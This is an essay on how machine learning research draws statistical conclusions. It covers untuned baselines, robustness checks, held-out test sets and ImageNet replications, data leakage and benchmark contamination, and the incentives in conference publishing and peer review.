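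A multiverse of training runs takes too much computation to run in full, and settings such as the learning rate can take any value in a range. To compare the optimisers SGD and Adam, Bell and colleagues trained networks at about a hundred combinations of learning rate and epsilon, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the results for the rest. After each batch of runs, they chose the new combinations that would most reduce the model's uncertainty. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates, and Adam did better when the rate was very low and perhaps when it was very high. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between the optimisers, and epsilon for almost none.

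However, each comparison used the same learning rate for both optimisers, whereas most researchers would tune it separately for each. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of optimiser may make little difference to the final score if the learning rate is suitable.

Some conclusions change less when the analysis changes. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) repeated a study in which researchers had used machine learning to classify texts and then tested for differences in the results. The new analysis varied the training data, the definition of verbal cues and the algorithm. The algorithms included two large language models. The choice of algorithm caused most of the variation in the estimates, but their direction largely agreed with the original study.

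### Weak and untuned baselines

Researchers usually tune a new method more than the methods they compare it with. The omitted-variable formula applies here too, with tuning as the omitted variable. If ten times as many tuning trials raise a score by 0.6 points, and a team runs 100 trials for its own method and ten for the baseline, the expected bias is 0.6 points, more than half of a one-point lead. Readers can calculate this only if the paper gives the number of trials for both methods.

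The best-known evidence comes from studies that tuned old and new methods equally. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom used the same automatic tuning for newer language networks and for the LSTM, a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a memory as it goes. The LSTM beat the newer designs. In 2018 Lucic and colleagues made a similar comparison of generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With enough tuning and repeated runs, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original version from 2014. Much of the newer GANs' reported advantage had probably come from using more computation.

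Both comparisons concern designs that researchers have mostly replaced, and the large improvements since then clearly did not come from tuning alone. But the problem persists in applied fields. In 2024 McGreivy and Hakim reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations that describe fluids. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared against a weak baseline.

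In this field, even a well-tuned baseline can be weak. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a finer grid is more accurate but slower. A fast, rough machine learning model can look hundreds of times faster than a solver on a very fine grid, when a solver on a coarse grid might produce an equally rough answer just as quickly. McGreivy and Hakim therefore want researchers to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and to use an efficient standard method for the problem.

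### Robustness checks that mislead

Economists have shown that sensitivity analyses can also make researchers too confident in their findings. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) examined the 56 papers that one leading applied economics journal published in 2023 and found that 52 explicitly reported robustness results. But researchers usually judge these results informally and often describe them as "qualitatively similar" to the main one.

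Most such checks change one thing at a time. In the example with 144 comparisons, a researcher who starts from the published comparison and changes a single choice can reach only eight of the other 143. These checks may reveal that a new method is fragile if it wins only with a particular prompt and a particular metric together. They will miss the fragility if the method loses only when two choices change together, just as an ablation study that removes one part at a time can miss interactions.

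A stable estimate may also be wrong. Lu and White (2014), in *Robustness checks and robustness tests in applied economics*, showed that passing the usual check, adding or removing variables, is neither necessary nor sufficient for an equation to capture a real cause. In the fertiliser example, an estimate that leaves out light would be wrong, but adding the colour of the farmer's tractor would barely change it. Removing light from an equation that includes it would change the estimate, but that is no reason to distrust the equation with light.

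Noisy estimates can also appear to agree. If the main estimate is 10 and a check gives 4 with a standard error of 5, an author can call the two compatible, although the check is also compatible with no effect. Jaeger, in *Robustness?*, notes that economists who call their estimates similar usually do not calculate how much estimates from the same data would differ by chance. He proposes calculating the smallest tolerance within which the estimates can be judged equivalent. This tolerance is larger when the estimates are noisy.

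Prallon's "robustness radius" is the smallest distance for which a test does not reject the hypothesis that all the checks lie within that distance of the main estimate. It is therefore a lower limit on the true disagreement. A large radius is good evidence that the choices matter, but a small one could mean either that the checks agree or that the data are too noisy to tell.

Authors also choose which checks to print. In *The Robustness Reproducibility of the American Economic Review*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues ran new checks on 17 papers from that journal. The later version of the study, quoted in a 2025 Marginal Revolution post of the same title, gives results for the checks that independent experts rated at least as valid as the original analysis. On average, 51% of these checks were statistically significant, ranging from 0% to 93% across papers, and the test statistics averaged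 70% of the original ones. If the original authors had picked at random among equally valid analyses, the new results should have been about as strong as the published ones, so they probably favoured analyses that gave strong results.

A larger project, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026), found less fragility when it reanalysed 110 papers from journals that require authors to share data and code. Of the estimates that were originally significant, 72% remained significant in the same direction. The share was 45% among the 96 reanalyses that changed how the outcome was measured. The median effect was 99% of its original size, which suggests that many of the results that lost significance had been close to the threshold. The 72% is probably optimistic, because the sample may be more reliable than economics as a whole and teams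 with more coding experience found more problems.

Authors who report a full multiverse analysis can't hide an unwelcome check, but they still decide which analyses to include. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) tried 3,072 versions of one study, and only six matched the original on all four outcomes. Matching all four is a strict requirement, however, and in about a third of the versions at least one of the statistical models could not be fitted. Some of those versions were probably not sensible analyses. According to *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a meaningful effect.

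Machine learning researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A researcher could test a new method with 100 slightly different prompts and find that it outperforms the other methods with every prompt, but leave out a well-tuned baseline that would have beaten it.

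## The held-out test set as a substitute for inference

Defenders of machine learning's limited use of inference can reply that the field has its own safeguards in held-out test sets and open competition on shared benchmarks, which economists rarely use to check their regressions.

### Breiman's two cultures

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the best-known defence of judging models by prediction. Leo Breiman, a statistician, describes nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as the weather, into outcomes, such as smog. Statisticians in the "data modeling culture" assume a formula for the inside of the box, such as a linear equation plus random noise, then estimate the numbers in it and check how well it fits. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians worked this way. The other 2%, many of them in other fields, belonged to the "algorithmic modeling culture". They treat the inside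 of the box as unknown, look for any program that predicts the outcomes well, and judge it by its accuracy on new data.

Breiman had formed this view as a consultant, working on projects whose results could be interpreted without a p-value. In one, he tried to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. He fitted equations to five years of data and tested them on the next two, and the project failed because the false alarm rate was too high. In another, he used 25,000 chemical compounds to build a decision tree that detects chlorine, and it was 95% accurate on 5,000 others.

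Breiman contrasts this with a study of university salaries, in which researchers fitted a linear equation with gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination. Breiman asks whether the data could answer the question at all, and whether a linear equation suited them. Standard tests of fit might not have revealed a problem, because when he simulated data with seven variables, they did not reject a linear equation until the true relationship was extremely non-linear. Unlike a p-value from a regression, a score on new data is valid even if the assumed formula is wrong.

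### The common task framework

Machine learning adopted this criterion partly because a funder needed it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research for the US military, supported much of the early work on artificial intelligence. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how researchers promised much more than they achieved. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA backed, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Government funding later fell, and DARPA's staff had no good way to tell whether researchers were making progress.

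In the late 1980s DARPA adopted what researchers now call the common task framework. The framework replaced grand goals with specific prediction problems, gave all groups the same training data, and scored their programs on unseen data. Bill Highleyman had outlined many of these principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition, and he mailed his data to other researchers. Unlike Highleyman, DARPA could require the groups it funded to use the method.

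According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the first results from DARPA's 1987 speech-to-text benchmark showed that the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods. The AI researchers might never have reported this in their own paper.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes much of the field's rapid progress to the modern form of this system, which combines three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and competing on public challenges. Each now takes a few clicks, and he calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility". A researcher can rerun another team's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about it.

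Donoho speculates that other techniques could have improved as fast as deep learning did if companies had invested as much in them under the same practices. He also describes the field's papers as stereotyped press releases for the data and code behind them. If he is right, a reader who searches a paper for confidence intervals will miss the evidence, which is in the data and code.

### What a test score estimates

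The held-out test set is itself a tool of statistical inference. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a model's test score is a good estimate of its performance on the whole population if the test data are independent of the model, drawn independently from that population, and numerous enough. Claims about other datasets, or about "image recognition" in general, need further assumptions.

Public benchmarks make it hard to keep the test data independent of the model. Statisticians would hold a test set back and use it once, but machine learning researchers publish theirs online, and thousands of teams adjust their methods after seeing the scores.

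Some reuse is harmless. Suppose researchers fix *k* models in advance and score all of them on *n* examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, the chance that any of the scores is off by more than *ε* is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With a million models and 50,000 test examples, all the scores are within about 1.3 percentage points of their true values with 95% probability. But the bound does not cover models that researchers chose because of earlier scores on the same test. Researchers who choose models this way might slowly fit the quirks of the test set, and they can find out only by collecting new data.

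### New pictures for ImageNet

ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, was central to the field in the 2010s. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin, which started the rise of deep learning. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared AlexNet with many later models on the 50,000 pictures that most papers use for testing. AlexNet classified 56.5% correctly and the best model 82.9%. The 95% interval for each score was less than half a percentage point either way, so the difference is clear without a significance test.

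To find out whether years of reuse had made such scores meaningless, which was its main question, the team built a new test set by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as it could. It collected photographs uploaded to the website Flickr at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to select the ones that showed the right object. At least ten workers judged each picture. The team then chose 10,000 pictures that workers had selected about as often as the original ones. It did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories.

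Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new score was close to a simple function of the old one:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

A five-point lead on the old pictures therefore became a lead of about 5.5 points on the new ones. The newest models lost the least accuracy, although they had the most tuning behind them and should have lost the most if researchers had been fitting quirks of the old test set. The team could not rule out that reuse had inflated all the scores by a similar amount, but it thought the new pictures were probably slightly harder.

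To check this, the team built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs. All three contained only correctly labelled pictures.

| How the team chose the pictures | Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change from the original scores |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Workers selected it most often in its category | 93% | +2.1 points |

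A data-cleaning detail that most papers would leave to an appendix changed the average score by 14 points, while the error bar for a score on 10,000 pictures is at most one point either way. This is good evidence for Recht's view, from his later blog posts, that systematic differences matter more than chance variation in sampling.

Recht and colleagues also give a simple model of how scores could fall while the order stays the same. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A program with skill *s* then has accuracy

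$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. Harder pictures raise *μ* and lower every score, but the more skilful program always stays ahead. For example, if harder pictures (with the same *σ*) reduce one program's accuracy from 80% to 68%, they reduce another's from 81% to 69.3%. The lead even grows, as it did in the experiment.

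The team does not present this as the true explanation. The programs' ranking is reliable only because each program has a single level of skill. If one program is better at recognizing dogs and another at recognizing trucks, a test set with more trucks could reverse their ranking.

### ImageNot

The new ImageNet pictures came from the same source and showed the same categories, and Recht and colleagues mostly reused models that others had already trained on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) set a harder test in *ImageNot* by asking whether researchers would have preferred the same network designs if the field had competed on a completely different dataset.

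Their dataset, ImageNot, matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 training pictures for each, but differs in most other ways. The categories are arbitrary nouns that do not appear in ImageNet. The pictures come from LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. No person checked the labels. A program trained only on text matched the captions to dictionary definitions of the categories, so it could not favour pictures that resembled ImageNet's. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained another network to identify which of the two datasets a picture came from, it was right 97% of the time.

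The researchers then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet to networks of the early 2020s. Because they knew which ranking to expect, they limited their tuning choices in advance. They started each design from its published ImageNet settings, gave each the same number of tuning attempts, and widened the search only if a model failed to train.

The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was far lower, about 60% instead of 85% for the best design and about 40% instead of 57% for AlexNet. But the best design's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets, and the correlation between the designs' relative accuracies on the two was 0.99.

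In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues from such results that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because rankings carry over to new data and scores do not. He accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they reward gaming and don't reflect real use. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they broke the statistical rules and worked anyway, for reasons that researchers are only starting to understand.

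Recht and colleagues agree that repeated evaluation on a test set is an effective way to improve image classifiers, but they are more pessimistic about what a score means. In particular, they doubt claims of "human-level" accuracy, because people's average score on CIFAR-10 was not significantly lower on the new pictures.

### Small gaps and unexplained gains

The evidence that rankings replicate is strongest for large differences, where few people would have asked for a statistical test anyway. It is weaker for the small leads that many papers report. On the original ImageNet pictures, the model PNASNet came first with 82.9% and its close relative NASNet came fourth with 82.5%. On the new pictures both scored 72.2%, with NASNet first and PNASNet third. The 95% intervals for the original scores overlapped, so a reader who saw them would have expected such changes.

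ImageNot has the same limit. The nine designs it compares span a decade of progress, so it is less surprising that they rank in the same order on ImageNet and ImageNot. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test pictures, the top two designs swapped places on both datasets. When they trained each design three times on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped.

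Model rankings also vary more on data that look less like ImageNet. *LOVM* (2023) tries to predict which image-text model will do best on a given dataset. Ranking the models by ImageNet score gives the same order every time, so it misses the changes in order between datasets.

A ranking that replicates also does not show why the top model won. In the ImageNot experiment, each design came with its own training recipe. AlexNet's recipe has 90 passes through the data, while the recipe for ConvNeXt, one of the newest designs, has up to 600 passes and several ways of altering and blending the pictures. The newer combinations of design and recipe did better on both datasets, but only an ablation would show how much of the gain comes from the design.

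The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, quoted by Andrew Gelman in *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics*, writes that getting a method to work on a dataset is a kind of statistical test. He considers it a very weak one, because researchers adjust settings by hand and report their best results. Gelman sees benchmark gains as one kind of evidence, along with mathematical theory, simulations and success in use, and thinks none of them is enough alone.

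### Whether rivals check

Donoho's argument depends on other researchers being able to rerun published work. In 2018 the organisers of a reproducibility challenge asked volunteers to try this with papers submitted to ICLR. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021) reports that only 32.7% of the attempts on 95 papers reproduced most of the work. The other papers were not necessarily wrong, since some volunteers may have lacked the computing power or experience. Code sharing has also become more common since then. But rerunning published work was a poor substitute for reporting error bars when about two thirds of the attempts did not reproduce most of it.

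Rerunning the code repeats any mistakes in it, so an exact rerun gives the same score even if the baseline was badly tuned or the test set was too small. To learn whether a method works, a rival researcher has to try it on new data or a new problem, and the result then depends on many other choices that researcher makes.

### Training on the web

A more serious threat is contamination, in which the training data include a benchmark's questions, their answers, or close copies. In the ImageNet era, researchers generally knew what was in the training set, but companies now train language models on a large part of the public internet, which may contain this material. Contamination violates the condition that the test data are independent of the model.

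A small amount of contamination can produce a statistically significant difference between equally capable models. Suppose two identical models would both score 80% on 1,000 questions, but one has seen the answers to 50 of them and gets all 50 right. It would have got about 40 of those right anyway, so it gains ten questions and scores 81%. If the models agree on everything else, McNemar's test finds ten questions that only the contaminated model got right and none that only the other did, which gives a p-value of 0.002. The test correctly shows that the difference isn't luck, but a careless reader would conclude that the contaminated model is more capable.

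Hardt's essay likens the comparison of models to one between a worse student who crammed for the exam and a better one who did not. He proposes letting every model cram. Researchers would fine-tune each one on the same examples of the task before testing it, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems lists a 2026 conference paper on this by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The remedy changes the question slightly, because someone who will use a model as it comes may care more about how it performs without extra training.

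Hardt also notes that language models can attempt almost any task, so benchmark designers average scores over many tasks. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones, so the stable rankings of the ImageNet era may not extend to these benchmarks.

Models are also becoming too good for people to grade easily, so researchers use other models as judges. Arawjo proposed using a small number of human grades to correct biased judges. Hardt reports that when the models being tested are at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

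### Leakage in applied science

Scientists in many other fields now use machine learning for prediction, and some accidentally invalidate their held-out tests through data leakage, in which a model's score benefits from information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews of errors from 17 fields, including medicine, genomics and computer security. Every review found leakage, and together they identified 329 affected papers. The total is a lower limit, because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. It also does not show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors.

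They divide leakage into eight types, in three groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| The training and test data are not fully separate | Researchers choose which variables to use by looking at all the data, including the test set |
| The model uses a variable it should not have | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for high blood pressure |
| The test data do not match the claim | Researchers test on new images of the same patients, but claim that the model works on new patients |

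Kapoor and Narayanan studied the prediction of civil wars in depth. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, and several papers reported that newer methods predicted wars far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers, 12 of which predicted civil war, tested on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained errors, and these were the only four that claimed a complex method had beaten logistic regression. If the errors had fallen on four of the 12 at random, the chance of their falling on those four would have been 1 in 495, so the leaks probably produced the claims.

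*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021), an earlier draft of the study, explains how the leaks arose. In a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing. The team filled the gaps with estimates that drew on the training and test data together, including whether a war had broken out. The filled-in test values therefore contained information about the outcomes the models were supposed to predict.

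Two later papers reused Muchlinski's filled-in dataset and so had the same problem. A fourth paper included variables from other datasets that recorded civil wars. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed those variables, none of the paper's models did better than predicting the same outcome as the year before.

With the errors corrected, the complex methods were no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

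The episode is mixed evidence for the idea that rivals check results by reusing them. Other researchers had published two critiques of Muchlinski's paper, and neither mentioned the leak. One of the critics then used the flawed dataset in his own study, which made the original claim look better supported than it was. But none of the errors was visible in the papers, and Kapoor and Narayanan could find them only because all four teams had shared their code.

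A significance test would not have revealed the leaks either, for the same reason that it does not reveal contamination. But nine of the 12 papers gave no test or measure of uncertainty for their comparisons, and at least one of them needed it because its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The new model in that paper had an AUC of 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95, and was not significantly better than any of the models it was compared with.

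### Machine learning as engineering

Much of the disagreement depends on what machine learning research is for. People who see it as engineering argue that its products are tools and should be judged by whether they work. An engineer can try a new spam filter on a small share of incoming mail and will soon notice if it fails. The engineer has plenty of data, the conditions keep changing, and a half-point difference hardly matters.

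Kapoor and Narayanan accept this for engineering. They also think prediction contests are fairly safe, because an independent organiser keeps the test data secret until the end. They recommend the common task framework to scientists for the same reason. The civil-war researchers, by contrast, held all the data themselves, and nobody was going to use their models in practice and notice that they failed. Scientific claims are also more sensitive to small differences in performance.

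The engineering argument is persuasive for a company that tests its own product on its own users. It is weaker for conference papers, which usually claim that a method is better in general. Readers who might adopt the method then each have to test it themselves.

### Economics or statistics

Economists mostly want to measure an effect, such as what a higher minimum wage does to employment. They cannot check the answer against a held-out test set, because nobody can observe the same restaurants in the same year both with and without the higher wage. Standard errors, natural experiments and robustness checks partly make up for this. A machine learning researcher who proposes a new classifier can check its predictions directly, so some of these tools are less necessary in machine learning.

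Statisticians who invent new methods are a closer comparison, and they seldom follow the standards they teach others. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, read 115 papers from two biostatistics journals that tested methods on simulated or real data. In 92% of them, the authors evaluated a method they proposed in the same paper. Only one stated its hypotheses explicitly. Lange and colleagues also cite a survey of 677 statistics papers with simulations, 99.9% of which presented their results only in tables and graphs, without any test.

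Statisticians have a partial excuse because they simulate their data and can often repeat an experiment thousands of times, until noise hardly matters. Machine learning researchers cannot produce new photographs or exam questions as easily, and they tend to use few datasets. In one survey that Lange and colleagues cite, more than 65% of 103 papers from major machine learning conferences used three or fewer datasets.

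Lange and colleagues regard a first paper on a new method as exploratory, meaning that it suggests an idea for others to test, and do not hold it to the standard of a clinical trial. Its authors know their own method best and want it to win. They may also have developed it on the same datasets they use to evaluate it, which is another kind of leakage. The remedy is to say so, and to leave firm conclusions to later studies by people with no stake in the result. By this standard, the main fault of many machine learning papers is that they present a promising first result as an established one.

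The contrast with economics may also fade as social scientists adopt benchmarks. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict young people's life outcomes, and all the models did badly. Some concluded that life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the scores alone cannot justify this conclusion, because the sample may have been too small or the data may have left out important causes.

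Eva Vivalt of the University of Toronto expects demand for benchmarks in the social sciences to grow as AI makes it cheaper to turn text and images into data. In *On Benchmarks*, she warns that once a benchmark affects which papers journals publish, researchers will start to behave strategically towards it, as economists and psychologists already do with the 0.05 threshold.

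## Incentives in publishing, reviewing and computing costs

Machine learning researchers already work under the kind of pressure that Vivalt expects to reach the social sciences. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) points out that hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat acceptance at a leading conference as evidence that a paper is good. Adding repeated runs or intervals burdens authors at several steps on the way to acceptance, and it is not clear that reviewers reward the extra work.

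### The author's calculation

Suppose a team compares its new method with five baselines on five datasets. Training each method once on each dataset takes 30 runs. If each run takes eight hours on one graphics processor and the team has eight processors, the experiment takes 30 hours. Using five random seeds increases this to 150 runs and more than six days, which the team may not have if it finished the method a week before the deadline. At two dollars per processor-hour, the cost rises from 480 to 2,400 dollars. If a model costs a million dollars to train, four more runs add four million dollars.

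The team could instead use the 120 extra runs to tune its own method. Tuning will probably raise the score that the paper prints in bold, while repeated runs only show how much that score varies. The SPICE team, for example, openly chose to use its budget for tuning.

Repeated runs can also overturn the claim. The table shows how often a team could report a win on one dataset if both methods' scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

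| Procedure | Training runs | Win reported if the methods are equally good | Win reported if the new method is half a point better |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of each, higher score wins | 2 | 50% | 76% |
| One run of the baseline, up to five of the new method, stopping at the first win | 2 to 6 | 83% | 97% |
| Five runs of each, higher average wins | 10 | 50% | 94% |
| Five runs of each, win only if a t-test is significant | 10 | 2.5% | 29% |

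If a team runs the baseline once and its new method up to five times, stopping as soon as the new method scores higher, it will report a win 83% of the time even when the methods are equally good. This is because each of the six runs is equally likely to be the best, and five of them belong to the new method. The significance test almost never finds a gain when the new method is no better, but it misses a real half-point gain 71% of the time.

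Extra runs help some authors, since averaging five runs instead of one raises a better method's chance of coming out ahead from 76% to 94%. But a team that has already won with one run has little reason to do more. When a method with a true half-point advantage wins a single comparison, its lead averages about 0.8 points, because the win is partly luck. Four more runs of each method would cut the expected lead to just under 0.6 points, which would usually not be significant.

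Let *V* be what an acceptance is worth to the team, *C* the cost of running everything once, and *p*₁ and *p*₅ the chances of acceptance with one and five runs. The extra runs pay off only if

$$(p_5 - p_1)\,V > 4C$$

If reviewers do not penalize missing intervals, a team that already has a winning result can expect *p*₅ to be no higher than *p*₁. The left side is then zero or negative, so the team should stop at one run however cheap computing becomes. If reviewers did penalize them, and five runs made acceptance ten percentage points more likely, the team in the example would gain from the extra runs if it valued an acceptance at more than 19,200 dollars.

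This model describes an author who cares only about acceptance, but most researchers also want to be right. It also doesn't explain why many papers omit intervals that reflect the limited number of test questions. These intervals need only a few lines of code and no extra training, so the cost of computing can explain missing runs with additional seeds but not missing intervals.

### Training in statistics

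Some authors may never consider statistical inference because nobody taught them the methods. Herrmann and colleagues cite a survey of 101 US undergraduate data science programmes, all of which included an introductory statistics course. But in computer science, the standard curriculum recommendations made statistics a core topic only in 2023. Herrmann and colleagues add that almost no study programme has a course on designing and analysing experiments, the training machine learning researchers need most. Many researchers in the field learned to reason through mathematical proofs, which give certainty about abstract objects but no practice in handling noisy measurements.

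The practical guides that researchers now write for one another support the same conclusion. Krishnamachari's minimum standard includes stating a hypothesis that could turn out false, deciding what counts as one independent observation, and showing where the method does not help.

The evidence above is about courses, and it is a guess that what researchers are taught explains the missing confidence intervals. Better training would not be enough, because psychologists and economists routinely learn statistics and still reported their results selectively.

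### What reviewers reward

The incentive to report confidence intervals depends on whether reviewers penalize their absence. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), reviewers applying the NeurIPS 2014 quality criterion had to ask whether theory or experimental results supported a paper's claims, and whether its authors were careful and honest about strengths and weaknesses. The criterion did not mention intervals, though a reviewer could read it as requiring them.

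Some reviewers do object when a paper has no significance tests. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) sorts the weaknesses that reviewers name into categories, including missing significance tests, missing ablations, comparisons where the authors tuned only their own method, and marginal or insignificant gains. An author who reports a confidence interval answers the complaint about missing tests but makes it easier for reviewers to complain about marginal gains.

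The closest thing to direct evidence comes from questionnaires that authors filled in when they submitted papers. At NeurIPS 2019, authors had to say whether their papers included information such as clearly defined error bars. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, but said they had described how they ran their experiments for 89%. Even if error bars were marked as not applicable for all of the other 11%, at least a quarter of all submissions had experiments for which the authors considered error bars irrelevant.

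Those authors do not seem to have been penalized for it. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, compared the NeurIPS answers with those from four conferences on natural language processing. For all but one of the NeurIPS questions about empirical results, papers marked "yes" were accepted at a below-average rate, and papers marked "not applicable" at an above-average rate. Theory papers may account for part of this. Pineau and colleagues found that the advantage of "not applicable" disappeared among papers whose reviewers considered the answers useful.

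At the language conferences, by contrast, papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, according to an analysis by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions from 2020 and 2021. Fewer than half of the submissions had a "yes" for reporting summary statistics such as means or error bars. Averaged over all the questions, a "yes" went with an acceptance rate only 1.6 percentage points higher than a "no". If running five seeds raised the example team's chance of acceptance by that much, the team would have to value an acceptance at 120,000 dollars to justify the extra 1,920 dollars. Even the 1.6 points may reflect more careful authors rather than a reward for reporting the information.

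Sharing code is a useful comparison because it takes little extra work once the experiments are done and does not shrink the headline gain. In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) found that ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 with code, data or other supplementary material had an acceptance rate of 44%, against 33% for the rest. Pineau and colleagues found higher review scores for NeurIPS papers with code, while Magnusson and colleagues found almost no difference in acceptance. Stronger teams may share more, so these findings don't prove that reviewers reward code. But authors were willing to adopt a new practice when it did not threaten their claims. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) found that the share of empirical papers with public code at five leading conferences rose from 13% in 2014 to 69%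 in 2024.

Authors can also leave out an experiment and add it only if a reviewer asks, since most conferences let them reply to reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues found that among ICLR papers that reached a decision in 2025, reviewers raised 30% of their ratings after the first round and lowered only 1.5%. Papers that one reviewer had scored well below the others were accepted 53% of the time if that reviewer raised the score, and 19% of the time if the score didn't change. Abramovich and Chechik found that authors often add ablations when they reply. It is harder to fit in five new training runs of every baseline.

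### Growth and inconsistent reviewing

The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. This tenfold increase is slightly overstated because IJCAI did not meet in 2014. Growth has since accelerated. ICLR reviewed 18,791 papers for its 2026 conference and 40,458 for 2027, and it limited each author to 20 submissions. By early November 2026, the 2027 papers had received 125,048 reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that each review takes three hours, so the first round of reviewing for this one conference would have taken 188 working years.

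A reviewer with three hours will probably look at the bold numbers and not check the statistics. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers reported looking at the code in only 2,255 of the 5,298 cases where they received it. But the evidence that the growth of conferences has made reviews worse is mixed. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured how much reviews contained, whether authors could act on the comments, and whether the comments referred to specific parts of the paper. They found no consistent decline in the typical review at several AI conferences. Their measures do not show whether reviewers checked the statistics or whether the reviewers were right.

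NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its decisions are by sending about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second experiment, which covered 882 papers in 2021. The reviewers did not know about it. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 papers were accepted by both. The committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, compared with an expected 35% if they had accepted papers at random.

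About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its reviews again. The share was about the same in 2014, when the conference received less than a fifth as many submissions, so growth had not made the decisions measurably more arbitrary.

Arbuzov and colleagues think that has since changed. They fitted a model in which each rating reflects a paper's quality, meaning whatever its reviewers agree on, plus random error. The estimated correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for ICLR 2023 to 0.19 for ICLR 2027. In their simulations, the chance that a paper in the top tenth would be rejected rose from 13% to 25%, and a rerun of the 2027 conference with new reviewers accepted only 47% of the papers originally accepted.

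These results come from a model of first-round scores, not from counts of wrong decisions. Overloaded reviewers do not seem to be the main cause. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more in 2025 than in 2023, but they gave fewer high ratings, so more papers scored near the threshold. Much of the drop in 2027 came from a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper.

Random decisions reduce the reward for improvements that reviewers may not notice, and they make it worthwhile to resubmit the same paper. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other, with no change to the text. Spending two weeks on extra runs might help an author's career less than spending them on another submission, although nobody has measured this. Many authors also underestimate their need for stronger evidence. In a survey that accompanied the experiment,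 the typical author estimated a paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, but the actual rate was about 26%.

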